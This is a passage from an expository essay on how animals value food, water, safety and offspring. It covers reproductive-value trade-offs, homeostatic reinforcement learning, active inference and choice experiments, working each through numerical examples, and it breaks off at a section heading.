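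Bowling and colleagues' equation for the value of a history has the same structure. Offspring correspond to the reward, and the chance of survival corresponds to the discount factor γ. Descendants would therefore be a coherent reward, but they arrive too late to learn from.

### One night's choice

Suppose a hungry, thirsty parent has time before dark to do only one of three things: eat, drink or tend its brood. If it does none of them, it has a 0.5 chance of surviving the night, and if it survives, it can expect 2 more offspring. A meal raises its chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.9, so it is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 offspring. A drink raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.6, so it is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 offspring. Tending the brood doesn't affect the parent's own survival but saves 0.6 offspring on average. The parent should therefore eat, because a meal adds the most expected offspring.

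| | Hungry | Already fed | Hungry and old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Drink | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Tending the brood | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

After one meal, the next adds only 0.05 to the parent's chance of survival. That is worth 0.1 offspring, so the parent now does best to tend its brood. (A drink can add no more than 0.1 to the chance of survival, which is already 0.9.) An old parent also does best to tend its brood, because although food helps it survive as much as before, it can expect only half an offspring if it lives.

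One meal is worth four drinks at any age, because food and water both act through survival and the value of the animal's future cancels out. The exchange rate between food and offspring does change with age. A meal is the better choice when 0.4 times the value of the parent's future exceeds 0.6, so the parent should switch to caring for its brood once that value falls below 1.5 offspring. Hunger, unlike age, should affect both exchange rates.

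The table doesn't count the fact that the parent also wakes up in better condition after the meal. If a fed survivor is worth 2.2 rather than 2, eating is worth 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.98. Dall and Boyd (2002), in *Provisioning under the risk of starvation*, model a parent that repeatedly faces this kind of choice, between foraging and feeding its young. An animal can also split its time, as in *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain*, where a model animal spends part of each period foraging and the rest on reproduction, such as courting, with diminishing returns.

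### Working backwards from a final date

The figure of 2 for tomorrow depends on what the animal will do tomorrow, which depends on its prospects for the day after. Biologists therefore start from a final date, such as the end of a season, give each possible state a value on that date, and calculate backwards.

Suppose a parent that is alive on the final date is worth 2. On each evening before then, the parent can either eat, which gives it a 0.9 chance of surviving, or tend its brood, which saves 0.6 young but gives the parent a 0.5 chance of surviving. To keep the calculation short, suppose also that nothing else about the parent's state changes.

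| Evenings left | Value if alive next morning | Eat | Tend the brood | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.60 | Eat |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 1.50 | Eat |
| 3 | 1.62 | 1.46 | 1.41 | Eat |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.33 | Tend |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.26 | Tend |

The better result in each row becomes the value of being alive in the row below. The parent should tend its brood through the fourth evening before the date, then feed itself on the last three. The best choice changes, even though the food and the brood are the same every evening, because early on the parent is less likely to live long enough to benefit from the final 2.

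Further back, the value settles at 1.2, whatever the value on the final date. McNamara and colleagues prove a related result for a long winter in which animals only try to survive. Far enough before spring, the value of low reserves relative to full ones does not depend on what a survivor gains when spring comes.

Including reserves in the state gives a larger table, which lists the best action for each level of reserves at each time. In one example, an animal forages by day and rests by night. At dusk, its state has a value of zero if its reserves will not last until morning, and a fixed positive value if they will. Calculating backward from dusk to dawn shows when the animal should take risks for food.

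Their simplest case of such a risk is a vole under cover, with food in the open and a hawk nearby. The vole should go out if the food would raise its value by more than the expected loss from the hawk, which is the probability of being caught times the value of a fed vole. Suppose that probability is 0.1 and food would raise a thin vole's value from 1.0 to 1.4. The gain of 0.4 exceeds the expected loss of 0.14, so it should go out. A plump vole gains less from the food and loses more if it dies. If food would raise its value from 1.9 to 2.0, the gain of 0.1 is smaller than the expected loss of 0.2, so it should stay put. If extra reserves bring diminishing returns, as is usually assumed, the vole should emerge only when its reserves are below a critical level, which falls as the danger rises.

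### Several trade-offs in one framework, and the choice of a worm

Most of this work treats two quantities at a time, such as energy and survival. In *A general framework for modelling trade‐offs in adaptive behaviour*, Houston, Fromhage and McNamara combine the separate trade-offs in one framework. A single action may change an animal's reserves, its risk of injury or death and its rate of reproduction, and they compare these effects by how much reproductive value each adds or removes. Comparing existing models revealed gaps, and they fill one with a new model of an animal that forages under the risk of predation while damage builds up in its body. In the equation above, damage can leave the animal's chance of surviving tonight unchanged and still count as a loss, because it lowers the animal's value tomorrow.

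The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, for example, takes one of two paths at the end of its first larval stage. On the fast path, it commits to growing up and reaches the next moult in 9 hours. The slow path takes up to 16 hours, but the worm can still become a dauer, a dormant larva that can survive for months without food. Avery (2014), in *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty*, estimates that a young worm in the wild has about a 4 per cent chance each hour of dying or getting permanently stuck. This gives it a 0.68 chance of completing the fast path and a 0.51 chance of completing the slow one.

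Avery uses one dauer as the unit of value. If conditions are certain to be good and a worm ready to grow up is worth 1 dauer, the fast path is worth 0.68 and the slow path 0.51, so the worm should take the fast path. If good and bad conditions are equally likely, and the growing worm is worth 2 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones, its average value is still 1 and the fast path is still worth 0.68. But a worm on the slow path can choose after it learns the conditions. It grows up if they are good, for a value of 2, and becomes a dauer if they are bad, for a value of 1. The average is 1.5, so the slow path is worth 1.5 times 0.51, or 0.76, which is more than the fast path.

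The best choice has reversed even though the fast path's average prospects are the same. The slow path resembles a financial option, which gives the right but not the obligation to buy a share later, and options are worth more when prices are unpredictable. In a fuller model based on option mathematics, the fast path must be worth at least 0.3 dauers before the worm should take it in a perfectly predictable world, and at least 2.4 dauers in a maximally unpredictable one.

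Avery also compares a worm that responds to uncertainty with one that responds only to average conditions. Even in a world designed to make uncertainty matter as much as possible, the second worm loses at most about 5 per cent of its value. Selection could act on a difference of that size if it came up often, but nobody knows how much uncertainty varies in the wild. The model also assumes that the worms' fates are independent, and it cannot explain why some worms do not become dauers even at very high doses of the pheromone that induces it. Avery suspects that they are hedging, since a strain whose worms all make the same choice can be wiped out at once.

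### How well the predictions hold up

The old parent in the example should put its brood first. Biologists call this terminal investment, and they expect anything that shortens an animal's future to have the same effect. They usually test the idea by giving animals something harmless, such as dead bacteria, that makes the immune system respond as if to an infection, and then measuring whether the animals put more into breeding.

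Foo, Lagisz and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of immune challenges on the mean and variance*, combined 96 papers of this kind on 54 species. They found no overall increase in reproductive investment, and the number of offspring and similar measures of output fell by about 9 per cent. Investment rose by about 18 per cent in old animals and fell by about 6 per cent in young ones. Neither change was clearly different from zero, but the two age groups clearly differed from each other. *Age, but not an immune challenge, triggers terminal investment* reports a similar pattern in an experiment on the Pacific field cricket.

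These results support the prediction about age better than the one about sudden threats. The theory can explain the weak response to threats, because an animal should switch only when its expected future falls below a break-even point, 1.5 in the example. A mild scare that lowers a young parent's future from 2 to 1.8 should make it protect itself, while the same scare might push an older parent below that point. But unless researchers can measure how far an injection lowers an animal's expected future, they can explain almost any response this way. Foo and colleagues also cite a model in which breeding damages the body. In that model, most threatened animals gain more by cutting back on reproduction.

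Gambles over food provide another test. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, describe an animal that is worth 5 if it eats enough to survive the night and 7 if it eats enough to also breed. Suppose it needs 4 units of food to survive and 6 to breed, and has three options that all average 5 units. A certain 5 units is worth 5. An even chance of 4 or 6 is worth (5 + 7)/2 = 6, because the animal survives either way and may also breed. An even chance of 2 or 8 is worth only (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5. The animal should therefore take the moderate gamble and refuse the large one, and biologists have observed animals preferring intermediate variability.

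Condition and status also affect such choices, as the theory predicts. Hunger or thirst changes the response to risk in mice and people. Among Siberian jays, breeding birds preferred the more variable food, while unrelated subordinates preferred the steadier one. But results within a species also vary with procedural details, such as the time between trials. Houston and Rosenström reviewed explanations based on fitness and others based on mechanisms, and concluded that neither kind yields a simple general account that the evidence supports.

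### A unit for the analyst

The egg-laying sea slug spares its eggs without calculating their worth, and other animals need not make such calculations either. Houston and Rosenström distinguish reproductive value (V) from how strongly some mechanism in the animal favours an option (M). This mechanism is fear of the hawk in the vole, and it can be an inherited, fixed threshold for choosing a path in a worm.

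McNamara and colleagues expect selection to produce rules of thumb that work well in the animal's usual surroundings. Many birds, for example, prefer to incubate the largest egg. This rule probably serves them well in the wild, but in experiments it leads them to sit on objects far too large to be eggs. This failure shows that the bird is following something other than reproductive value, but it does not refute the theory, which applies only to conditions like those in which the behaviour evolved. Selection also does not always maximise fitness. McNamara and colleagues mention genetic systems in which it lowers a population's average fitness.

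Biologists seldom measure reproductive value directly and often use food intake instead. McNamara and colleagues explain when this is reasonable. An animal storing energy for breeding produces more young if it gains more energy, and one that needs time for other activities benefits from getting its food quickly. Over a long period, maximizing the net rate of energy gain usually meets both needs. Food intake fails as a substitute when getting food is dangerous, or when the benefit is not proportional to the amount, as for an animal that needs 4 units to survive and 6 to breed.

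Food affects survival and reproduction through more than the energy it supplies. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Macronutrient balance dictates lifespan and reproduction in a beetle, Tenebrio molitor*, raised mealworm beetles on 35 diets with different amounts of protein and carbohydrate. Beetles that took in more calories lived longer and laid more eggs, but the best mixture for lifespan differed from the best for egg laying. Females lived longest when protein made up about 42 per cent of the protein and carbohydrate they ate. They laid the most eggs over a lifetime at 57 per cent and laid fastest at 64 per cent. Given a choice of foods, the beetles settled near 50 per cent, between the best mixtures for lifespan and egg laying.

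How much carbohydrate a gram of protein is worth therefore depends, even for one beetle, on how many eggs a longer life is worth. Sex matters too. In *Sex-specific effects of protein and carbohydrate intake on reproduction but not lifespan*, Jensen, McClure and colleagues (2015) found that male fruit flies lived longest and produced offspring fastest on the same diet, while females lived longest on one diet and produced offspring fastest on another.

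### Borgstede's definition of reinforcer value

Psychologists call an event a reinforcer if it makes the behaviour that led to it more frequent, and they usually measure its value by how much behaviour it produces. Using that value to explain behaviour is circular. A rat presses a lever more for sugar than for starch because sugar is more reinforcing, and the evidence that sugar is more reinforcing is that the rat presses more. Borgstede avoids this circularity by defining reinforcer value in terms of fitness. The value of spending a little more time on a behaviour is how much that extra time raises the animal's expected fitness.

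The value of spending extra time on an activity is the product of three numbers: how many more events the extra time brings, how much each event changes survival or births, and the reproductive value of the survivor or newborn. If another hour at the river brings 2 more drinks, each drink adds 0.05 to the chance of survival, and a survivor is worth 2 offspring, the hour is worth 2 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.2 offspring. If an event has several effects, the value of each is added to the total. Borgstede counts a surviving animal as one of its own offspring, so effects on survival and births can be added together.

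Unlike a fixed list of rewards, the definition predicts that the strength of reinforcement depends on the animal's condition. Events that help an animal to breed should reinforce behaviour more strongly when the animal is in good condition, and events that help it to survive should reinforce behaviour more strongly when it is in poor condition. Borgstede also criticises Singh and colleagues, who simulated the evolution of rewards, for measuring fitness by food intake, because the effect of food intake on fitness varies with the species and its surroundings.

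In the main worked example, an animal divides its time between two food patches, one with plenty of poor food and the other with a small amount of rich food. Animals in such experiments often "match", dividing their time in proportion to the food they get from each option. Matching would put this animal in the first patch for 80 per cent of the time, which under Borgstede's formulas also brings in the most food. Total reinforcer value is highest when the animal spends 58.5 per cent of its time there. Moving from matching to this split lowers the food rate from 0.50 to about 0.47, which an observer who counted only food would consider a mistake, but it raises the combined contribution to survival from 0.80 to 0.84.

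Borgstede then simulated 100 such choices in random environments. The ratio of food rates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how the simulated animals divided their time, and the ratio of reinforcer values accounted for all of it. The simulation assumes that animals maximise this quantity, so the perfect fit is not evidence about real animals. To test the definition, researchers would have to measure how each food affects survival and births, and calculate the values before observing what the animals choose.

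The link between reinforcement and fitness depends on a similar assumption, that behaviour maximises both at once. Borgstede leaves open whether it does. The model also requires learning to be fast compared with the stages of life, and it treats the population as stable and of one sex. It leaves out learning from others and effects on relatives.

The model assumes that the values of different behaviours add up, which is its most troublesome assumption for an animal with several needs. In the patch example, the contributions of two sufficiently nourishing foods to the probability of survival would add up to more than 1, which is impossible. Food and water are a harder case, because a meal does little for an animal about to die of thirst. Borgstede acknowledges that laboratory experiments have shown such effects when goods cannot replace each other, and suggests that the model still works if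 these effects are small in the wild.

Borgstede does not assume that the brain represents reinforcer value. A body that rewards drinking must rely on something it can detect, such as the concentration of its blood.

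## Physiological theory: reward as the relief of bodily need

A body dies if its temperature, the concentration of its blood or its blood sugar strays too far from normal. It can sense all three, but it cannot sense its expected number of descendants. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull based a theory of learning on departures from the body's best state, which he called needs. He called the motivation that a need produces a drive. In his theory, animals learn to repeat whatever reduces a drive, so food rewards a hungry rat because it makes the rat less hungry.

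Drive reduction was the leading theory of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but several facts counted against it. Animals often eat and drink before they lack anything. People work for money, which relieves no bodily need by itself. Animals do not learn to work for food delivered straight into a vein, even though it relieves hunger. The theory also did not explain how a thirsty animal finds its way to the river. In 2011, Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, proposed to fix these problems by using drive reduction as the reward in reinforcement learning. Their theory, homeostatic reinforcement learning, is named after homeostasis, the body's upkeep of stable internal conditions. Money and the path to the river then gain value through ordinary reinforcement learning, because they predict relief.

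### Drive as a distance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the body's internal state H as a list of levels h₁, h₂ and so on, one for each quantity that the body regulates. The set point H* is the list of best levels. Drive measures how far apart the two lists are:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

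The vertical bars give the size of each gap whatever its direction, so too much water counts in the same way as too little. The exponent n controls how far a large gap outweighs several small ones, and m controls how strongly the formula compresses the total. If a meal or a drink changes the internal state by K, its reward is the drive before minus the drive after:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

When n and m are both 2, drive is the straight-line distance to the set point. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water. Its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. A drink that removes the water shortfall reduces drive from 5 to 3, for a reward of 2. A meal that removes the food shortfall instead reduces drive from 5 to 4, for a reward of 1. If the animal were thirsty but not hungry, the same drink would reduce drive from 4 to 0, for a reward of 4, so hunger halves the reward for water in this example.

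This interaction comes from the assumed shape of the drive. With n = 2 and m = 1, drive is the sum of squared shortfalls, as in the example of the animal choosing between three plans. The total is then 25, and the drink reduces drive by 16 whether or not the animal is hungry. The last row of the table uses n = 4 and m = 2. The numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Shape of the drive | Drink, when also hungry | Same drink, when not hungry | First and last unit of the drink, when not hungry | Worth of the drink in meals, when also hungry |
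|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 2 | 4 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 16 | 16 | 7 and 1 | 1.8 |
| Square root of summed fourth powers | 9.4 | 16 | 7 and 1 | 4 |

With straight-line distance, the needs compete, but an animal with a single need gets as much reward from the last sip as from the first. With the sum of squares, the needs don't compete, but the first sip is more rewarding than the last. Keramati and Gutkin want both competition between needs and diminishing reward, so they require n > m > 1, as in the last row. The exchange rate between water and food ranges from 1.8 to 4 across the rows, although the animal's body and the drink are the same in each.

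The formula also adds a gap in food to a gap in water, which requires measuring both on one scale. If the water shortfall counted as 8 units instead of 4, straight-line distance would make the drink worth about ten meals. The scale has to come from outside the equation. In *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control*, Hulme, Morville and Gutkin (2019) offer a possible basis for it. They suggest that drive has properties compatible with curves that relate the body's state to its chance of survival, which Yoshida and colleagues adopt as one interpretation. A body whose drive followed such a curve closely would trade food for water at roughly the rate that selection favours. This assumes only that selection shaped the curve, not that the body computes its chance of survival.

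### Why relief adds up to stability

An animal whose drive starts at D₀ and then passes through D₁, D₂ and D₃ receives D₀ − D₁ as its first reward, D₁ − D₂ as its second, and so on. With a discount factor γ, its total is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁, for instance, appears with a minus sign in the first bracket and again, multiplied by γ, in the second, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms gives

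total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change its starting drive, so it can raise its total reward only by lowering the weighted sum of later drives. The behaviour that collects the most reward therefore also keeps the body closest to its set point over time.

The animal with a drive of 5 can drink and then eat, or eat and then drink. Drinking first gives rewards of 2 and then 3, for a discounted total of 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 when γ is 0.9. Eating first gives rewards of 1 and then 4, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The formula gives the same totals, 5 − 0.1 × 3 and 5 − 0.1 × 4. Drinking first is better because the animal's drive is 3 instead of 4 between the two actions.

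Without discounting, γ is 1 and the weighted sum drops out. Both orders then give a total reward of 5, as does any other route to the set point. An animal could let its drive climb from 5 to 50, losing 45, then relieve it, gaining 50, and still end with 5. With γ at 0.9, the total for that detour would be 0. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount future rewards for reward-seeking to keep them stable.

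A reviewer disputed that conclusion in the reviews published with Keramati and Gutkin's paper, objecting that discounting solves a problem that arises only within the formalism, since a real animal that reaches 45°C would not survive to collect the reward for cooling down. The reviewer thought it more plausible that animals discount because the future is hard to predict. Keramati and Gutkin kept the mathematics but withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation. Their result depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If an animal were instead penalized at every moment by the amount of its drive, a learner that minimized the total penalty over a fixed period would stay close to the set point without discounting.

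With discounting, the two schemes favour the same behaviour but differ in how easy they make it to learn. Under a steady penalty, an animal that drinks still receives −3 because it is still hungry, whereas under relief it receives +2 as soon as it drinks. Yoshida and colleagues connect this to reward shaping, a method in which engineers add rewards for progress to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best.

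Another reviewer rightly pointed out that the proof holds only inside the theory, because Keramati and Gutkin define reward so that it must hold. The algebra shows that a learner built this way would look after its body, but experiments are needed to find out whether animals are built this way.

Keramati and Gutkin answered the point about lethal temperatures with a simulation. A learner with no prior knowledge started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at a time. It drifted back to the set point because every step away was punished and long runs in the wrong direction are unlikely by chance. In a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. But among 100,000 such learners, each taking 1,500 steps, the furthest reached 61, so at least one would have died if the lethal limit were 50. The scheme also relies on small steps and would not protect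 an animal from a danger that kills at the first encounter.

### How well the theory fits animal behaviour

Anticipation was one of the facts Hull's theory could not explain. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, and in 1980 Mansfield and Cunningham injected rats with it every day after a distinctive cue, then took their temperature every 30 minutes for two hours. It fell significantly on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the alcohol and became warmer than normal, because they had learned to heat themselves in response to the cue.

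Heating a body that is already at its set point increases drive, so Hull's theory would make it punishing. A learner that adds up discounted rewards over time can still come to prefer it. Suppose that alcohol lowers a rat's temperature by 2 degrees and that the rat can warm itself by 1 degree beforehand. Let drive be the square of the distance from the set point, and let each step of delay multiply a reward by 0.9. If the rat does nothing, its drive stays at 0, rises to 4 and returns to 0, for a total reward of −0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 4) = −0.36. If it warms itself first, its drive rises to 1, stays there and returns to 0, for a better total of −0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 1) = −0.19. If drive were the distance itself instead of its square, doing nothing would be slightly better, at −0.18 against −0.19, so the shape of the drive function matters here too.

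Keramati and Gutkin ran a fuller version with 500 simulated animals. At the cue, each animal could start a warming response or do nothing, and the alcohol followed an hour later. The reward for each choice was the discounted relief over 24 hours. The simulated animals learned to warm themselves, and like the rats' body temperature, theirs overshot when the alcohol did not come.

The theory also reproduces the effects of portion size and deprivation. In a progressive ratio test, a rat must press a lever more times for each successive reward, and the experimenter records when it gives up. Rats keep pressing longer for larger rewards and when they are hungrier, but almost any theory in which hunger matters would predict this. The claim that needs suppress one another is more distinctive, and Keramati and Gutkin cite a good deal of evidence for it: thirst weakens responses for food, hunger weakens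 responses for water, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

However, finding that thirst suppresses the reward for food does not establish the shape of the drive, because eating may make the thirst worse. Suppose drive is the sum of the squared deficits, so that needs do not interact, but digesting a dry meal uses up 1 unit of water. If an animal short of 3 units of food and 4 of water eats its fill, its drive goes from 9 + 16 to 0 + 25, and the meal gives no reward. If the animal had not been thirsty, the reward would have been 9 − 1 = 8. To test whether the needs interact or the food just worsens thirst, an experimenter would need a food that does not change the water balance.

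The third old objection concerned food and water that bypass the mouth. In a 1969 experiment by McFarland, thirsty birds learned to peck a green key for water. McFarland then disconnected the green key and offered a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount through a tube into the stomach for the other. The first group soon switched to the yellow key, then pecked less as their thirst faded. The second group never switched, even though water in the stomach did quench thirst. When McFarland varied the share delivered through the tube, the birds stopped after the same total amount of water regardless of the share.

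Keramati and Gutkin explain this by separating what a drink does from what it tastes like. The body computes reward from an estimate, K̂, which it bases on taste and smell:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The internal state still changes by the true amount, K. Water delivered through a tube is not tasted, so K̂ and the reward are both zero, although thirst falls. An estimate is fast because the reward arrives with the first sip, without waiting for the gut. It can also be wrong, as with saccharin, which tastes as if it will relieve hunger but does not. In a simulation of a bird that received half its water by mouth and half by tube, the learner came to expect half as much from each peck, pecked more slowly and stopped at the same total. The theory therefore predicts that animals will reach satiety sooner when more of the water passes through the mouth.

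The experiments on food are less clear-cut. In their 2011 paper, Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that rats quickly learned to run down an alley for milk they could drink, but not for milk delivered into the stomach. But in a 1952 comparison cited in the 2014 paper, Miller and Kessen found that milk in the stomach could reward learning, though less strongly than milk by mouth. In a 1976 experiment by Trojniar and Cytawa, described in *Ingestive Classics* from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, rats first pressed a bar for liquid food by mouth and then received it in the stomach. They pressed vigorously in the first session, then less and less over the next nine, much like rats that received water or nothing. Rats that received morphine by the same tube kept pressing.

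Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, that the signal sustaining food's reward value arises during digestion, below awareness. Taste is then a predictor, like the sound of the fridge for the dog, and stops being rewarding if no nutrition follows. Keramati and Gutkin cite a result by Beeler and colleagues that is consistent with this, in which taste without nutrition failed to keep food rewarding. The two accounts are compatible if the body learns and corrects K̂, but they differ on whether the learner's first reward signal comes from the tongue or the gut.

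Some eating relieves no bodily need. To account for overeating very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus T to the reward. When drive is the squared distance from the set point, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/2K, where K is the size of a bite. With bites of 1 unit and a bonus of 4, the animal behaves as though its set point were 2 units higher. Simulated animals that began 50 units below the set point settled above it on tasty food and at it on ordinary food. The bonus describes overeating, but this part of the reward does not come from drive, and a modeller could fit almost any amount of overeating by choosing the size of the bonus.

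What an animal has learned may lag behind changes in its needs. In the equation, the reward changes as soon as the internal state does, but a habit stores only an old value. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain multiplies the values of all its habits by the ratio of the new drive to the old one. If the animal with shortfalls of 3 in food and 4 in water eats, its drive falls from 5 to 4, so its habit of going to the river weakens by a fifth, even though the reward for drinking has doubled from 2 to 4. The rule works best when all needs rise and fall together. Planned actions can lag too. Rats that learn to press a lever while hungry have to taste the food again in their new state before a change in hunger alters their pressing. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) concludes from such work that animals partly learn in which states a food is worth having. Mollenauer's rats, which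 slowed in the alley immediately after a meal, show that some responses do adjust directly.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning predicts that the value of a drink rises with its size and then falls. An animal 4 units short of water gains nothing from being made to drink 8, because it ends up as far above the set point as it was below. Several earlier, simpler models instead multiply the size of a reward by the animal's need, so a drink twice as large is always worth twice as much.

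One reviewer of an early version of the 2014 paper complained that its quantitative results seemed to come from tuning free parameters, and asked that a model fitted to one set of data at least reproduce another. In 2025 Yoshida and colleagues, who include Gutkin, reported more successes, including models of salt appetite and addiction, dopamine recordings that vary with bodily need, and robots trained on drive reduction. Yoshida and colleagues require only that drive be lowest at the set point and rise with distance from it. This is a weaker claim than specifying a particular pair of exponents, and the exchange rates between needs still have to be measured.

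### Offspring, sex and curiosity

Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards tied to a regulatory system. They acknowledge that staying alive is a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice their own survival for it. A parent whose only reward is the relief of its own hunger and thirst has no reason to tend its brood instead of eating, even when it should.

A modeller could add the needs of the young to the parent's list of gaps. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) does something similar for simulated partners, whose rewards also depend on each other's needs. Suppose a parent is short of 3 units of food and 4 of water, and its chick is short of 12 units of food. If the drive is the straight-line distance from the set points, it is 13. Feeding the chick until its gap closes gives a reward of 8, while closing the parent's water gap gives only about 0.6,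 so the parent feeds the chick. But if a hawk takes the chick, the third gap disappears, the drive falls from 13 to 5, and the parent receives a reward of 8 for losing its young. A set point for the number of living young would prevent this, but the modeller must say what the number is and why one more would be a punishment.

Sex has no obvious level to return to either, and an animal does not die for lack of it. Hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, which looks like competition between needs, but the equation can represent that only if someone invents a sexual shortfall. Curiosity is even harder to represent, because at the set point every change in the internal state increases drive, so a fed, warm and watered kitten gets no reward from chasing a piece of string. Exploration can earn reward later if it leads to water, and Yoshida and colleagues accept separate rewards for novelty as a complement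 to the relief of need. The learner then needs a rule for weighing novelty against relief, which the drive equation does not provide.

Experiments have since shown that hunger alters parenting and helping, through brain circuits that these behaviours share with feeding. Yoshida and colleagues call this an intriguing challenge to the theory and speculate that a drive with several parts could account for these findings.

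### Goals as set points

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield try to extend the theory beyond the body. They start from the fact that there is no numerical reward in nature, which they call the "reward paradox". They propose that people learn new set points for such things as money, status and health, and that reward is progress toward them. A student who has decided to become a lawyer values law school, exams and tonight's party according to whether they bring her closer to that goal, rather than searching every possible future for the one with the most reward.

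The formula again measures a distance, now across goals as well as needs, so people should prefer balanced bundles. Juechems and colleagues tested this with a virtual zoo in which payment depended on the number of whichever animal was scarcer, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Participants gave about equal weight to the number of animals on offer and to the imbalance in their zoo. But the payment rule made balance profitable, so an ordinary reward maximiser that kept count of its animals would have behaved in much the same way. Juechems and Summerfield also caution that the lions and elephants were both ultimately exchanged for money.

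They also cite New York taxi drivers who went home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. They concede, though, that getting richer does not always reduce the desire for more money, and that animals eat and drink some things, such as saccharin, purely for pleasure.

Juechems and Summerfield's treatment of risk needs a different drive from Keramati and Gutkin's. Small birds gamble on food at dusk when a steady supply would not get them through the night, and Juechems and Summerfield treat the amount they need as a set point. Suppose a bird is 10 units short and can choose between a sure 5 and an even chance of 10 or nothing. If the drive is the square of the shortfall, the sure 5 leaves a drive of 25 and the gamble leaves 50 on average, so the bird takes the sure 5 and starves. To make it gamble, a modeller has to choose exponents that make the last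 units before the set point reduce the drive most, but these would also make a well-fed animal reckless about small losses.

The hardest thing for this account to explain is where goals come from. Hunger and thirst plausibly have innate set points, but the desire to be a lawyer is not innate. If people choose goals because reaching them is rewarding, and reward is progress toward a goal, the account is circular. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that goals grow out of simpler needs, or that people copy them from friends and advertisements, but admit that they do not know.

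### Improbability in place of reward

Active inference, which grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, does not use reward. An animal of a given species occupies only a small part of the range of possible bodily states. The surprise of a state is −ln p, where p is the probability of finding the animal in that state. Surprise here is a technical term for improbability and implies no feeling. The animal acts to make its observations unsurprising. If a certain level of thirst has a probability of 0.1 and a certain level of hunger has a probability of 0.01, their surprises are 2.3 and 4.6, so the hunger is more urgent.

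Measuring need as surprise offers an answer to the problem of scale, because grams and millilitres both become probabilities. Keramati and Gutkin argue that their drive, D, is the same quantity as surprise if the probability p of a bodily state is proportional to e raised to the power −D. A drive that is a sum of squares then corresponds to bell-shaped distributions, and each shortfall is measured relative to how much that quantity usually varies. If water varies little and fat varies a lot, a small lack of water matters as much as a large lack of fat. The correspondence also relates the interaction between needs to whether they occur independently. When hunger and thirst are independent, their probabilities multiply and their surprises add, so hunger doesn't change the value of a drink. A drive based on straight-line distance implies that hunger and thirst tend to vary together.

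One reviewer of the 2014 paper, who wrote as the originator of the free energy principle, objected that arbitrary exponents and discount factors undermine the claim that the behaviour is optimal. In the reviewer's own approach, the unpredictability of an animal's world determines how much it should discount the future. Keramati and Gutkin reply that evolution sets the exponents and the set points. They add that the two theories work at different levels, since theirs describes an algorithm for computing reward and improving actions. They also note that their theory can draw on decades of conditioning research.

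The probabilities raise a similar question. They cannot be how often an animal has experienced each state in its own life, because thirst is common in a long drought and still has to be bad. They must instead reflect how well each state suits the species, which makes them close to a ranking of preferences. Critics also ask why an animal that avoids surprise does not sit in a dark, quiet room, where little happens. Defenders answer that the animal would soon grow hungry there, and that hunger is improbable for an animal of its kind. This answer works, but it depends entirely on the probabilities assigned to bodily states. For most animals, nobody has measured these independently, so researchers have to infer them from the animals' choices, as they would infer n and m.

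## Choice experiments: what animals give up for food, salt, warmth and young

An experimenter can infer an animal's exchange rate between two goods by making it give up some of one to get more of the other. The online essay *Viewing animals as economic agents* describes a simple case. A rat will usually eat a pellet from a bowl rather than press a lever ten times for an identical one. If the experimenter keeps enlarging the lever's pellet, the rat eventually starts pressing. The extra food required measures how much the rat prefers to avoid ten presses.

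### Finding the point of indifference

The same method works for two goods. The experimenter holds one fixed and varies the other until the animal chooses each about half the time. Suppose a rat is indifferent between a pellet and 0.2 ml of water, and also between 0.2 ml of water and 0.5 ml of weak salt solution. If the rat values all three goods on one scale, it should also be indifferent between the pellet and 0.5 ml of salt solution. If it is instead indifferent only when offered 0.8 ml, no single set of values fits its choices. This check is stricter than transitivity, which only requires the rat to rank the goods in a consistent order.

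Each reward a rat swallows changes its needs, so the value being measured shifts during a long session. Experimenters therefore use small rewards or keep the food from reaching the gut. They can also vary how often a reward comes. A rat can spend as much time on a weak sugar solution that arrives often as on a strong one that arrives rarely. In 1976 Miller used this kind of trade-off to compare three types of seed in pigeons.

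Perfectly consistent choices show only that an animal behaves as if it had a single scale of value, because a set of priorities might produce the same choices. A more demanding test is to offer two goods together and see whether the animal values the pair at the sum of their separate values.

### Sugar against an electric current

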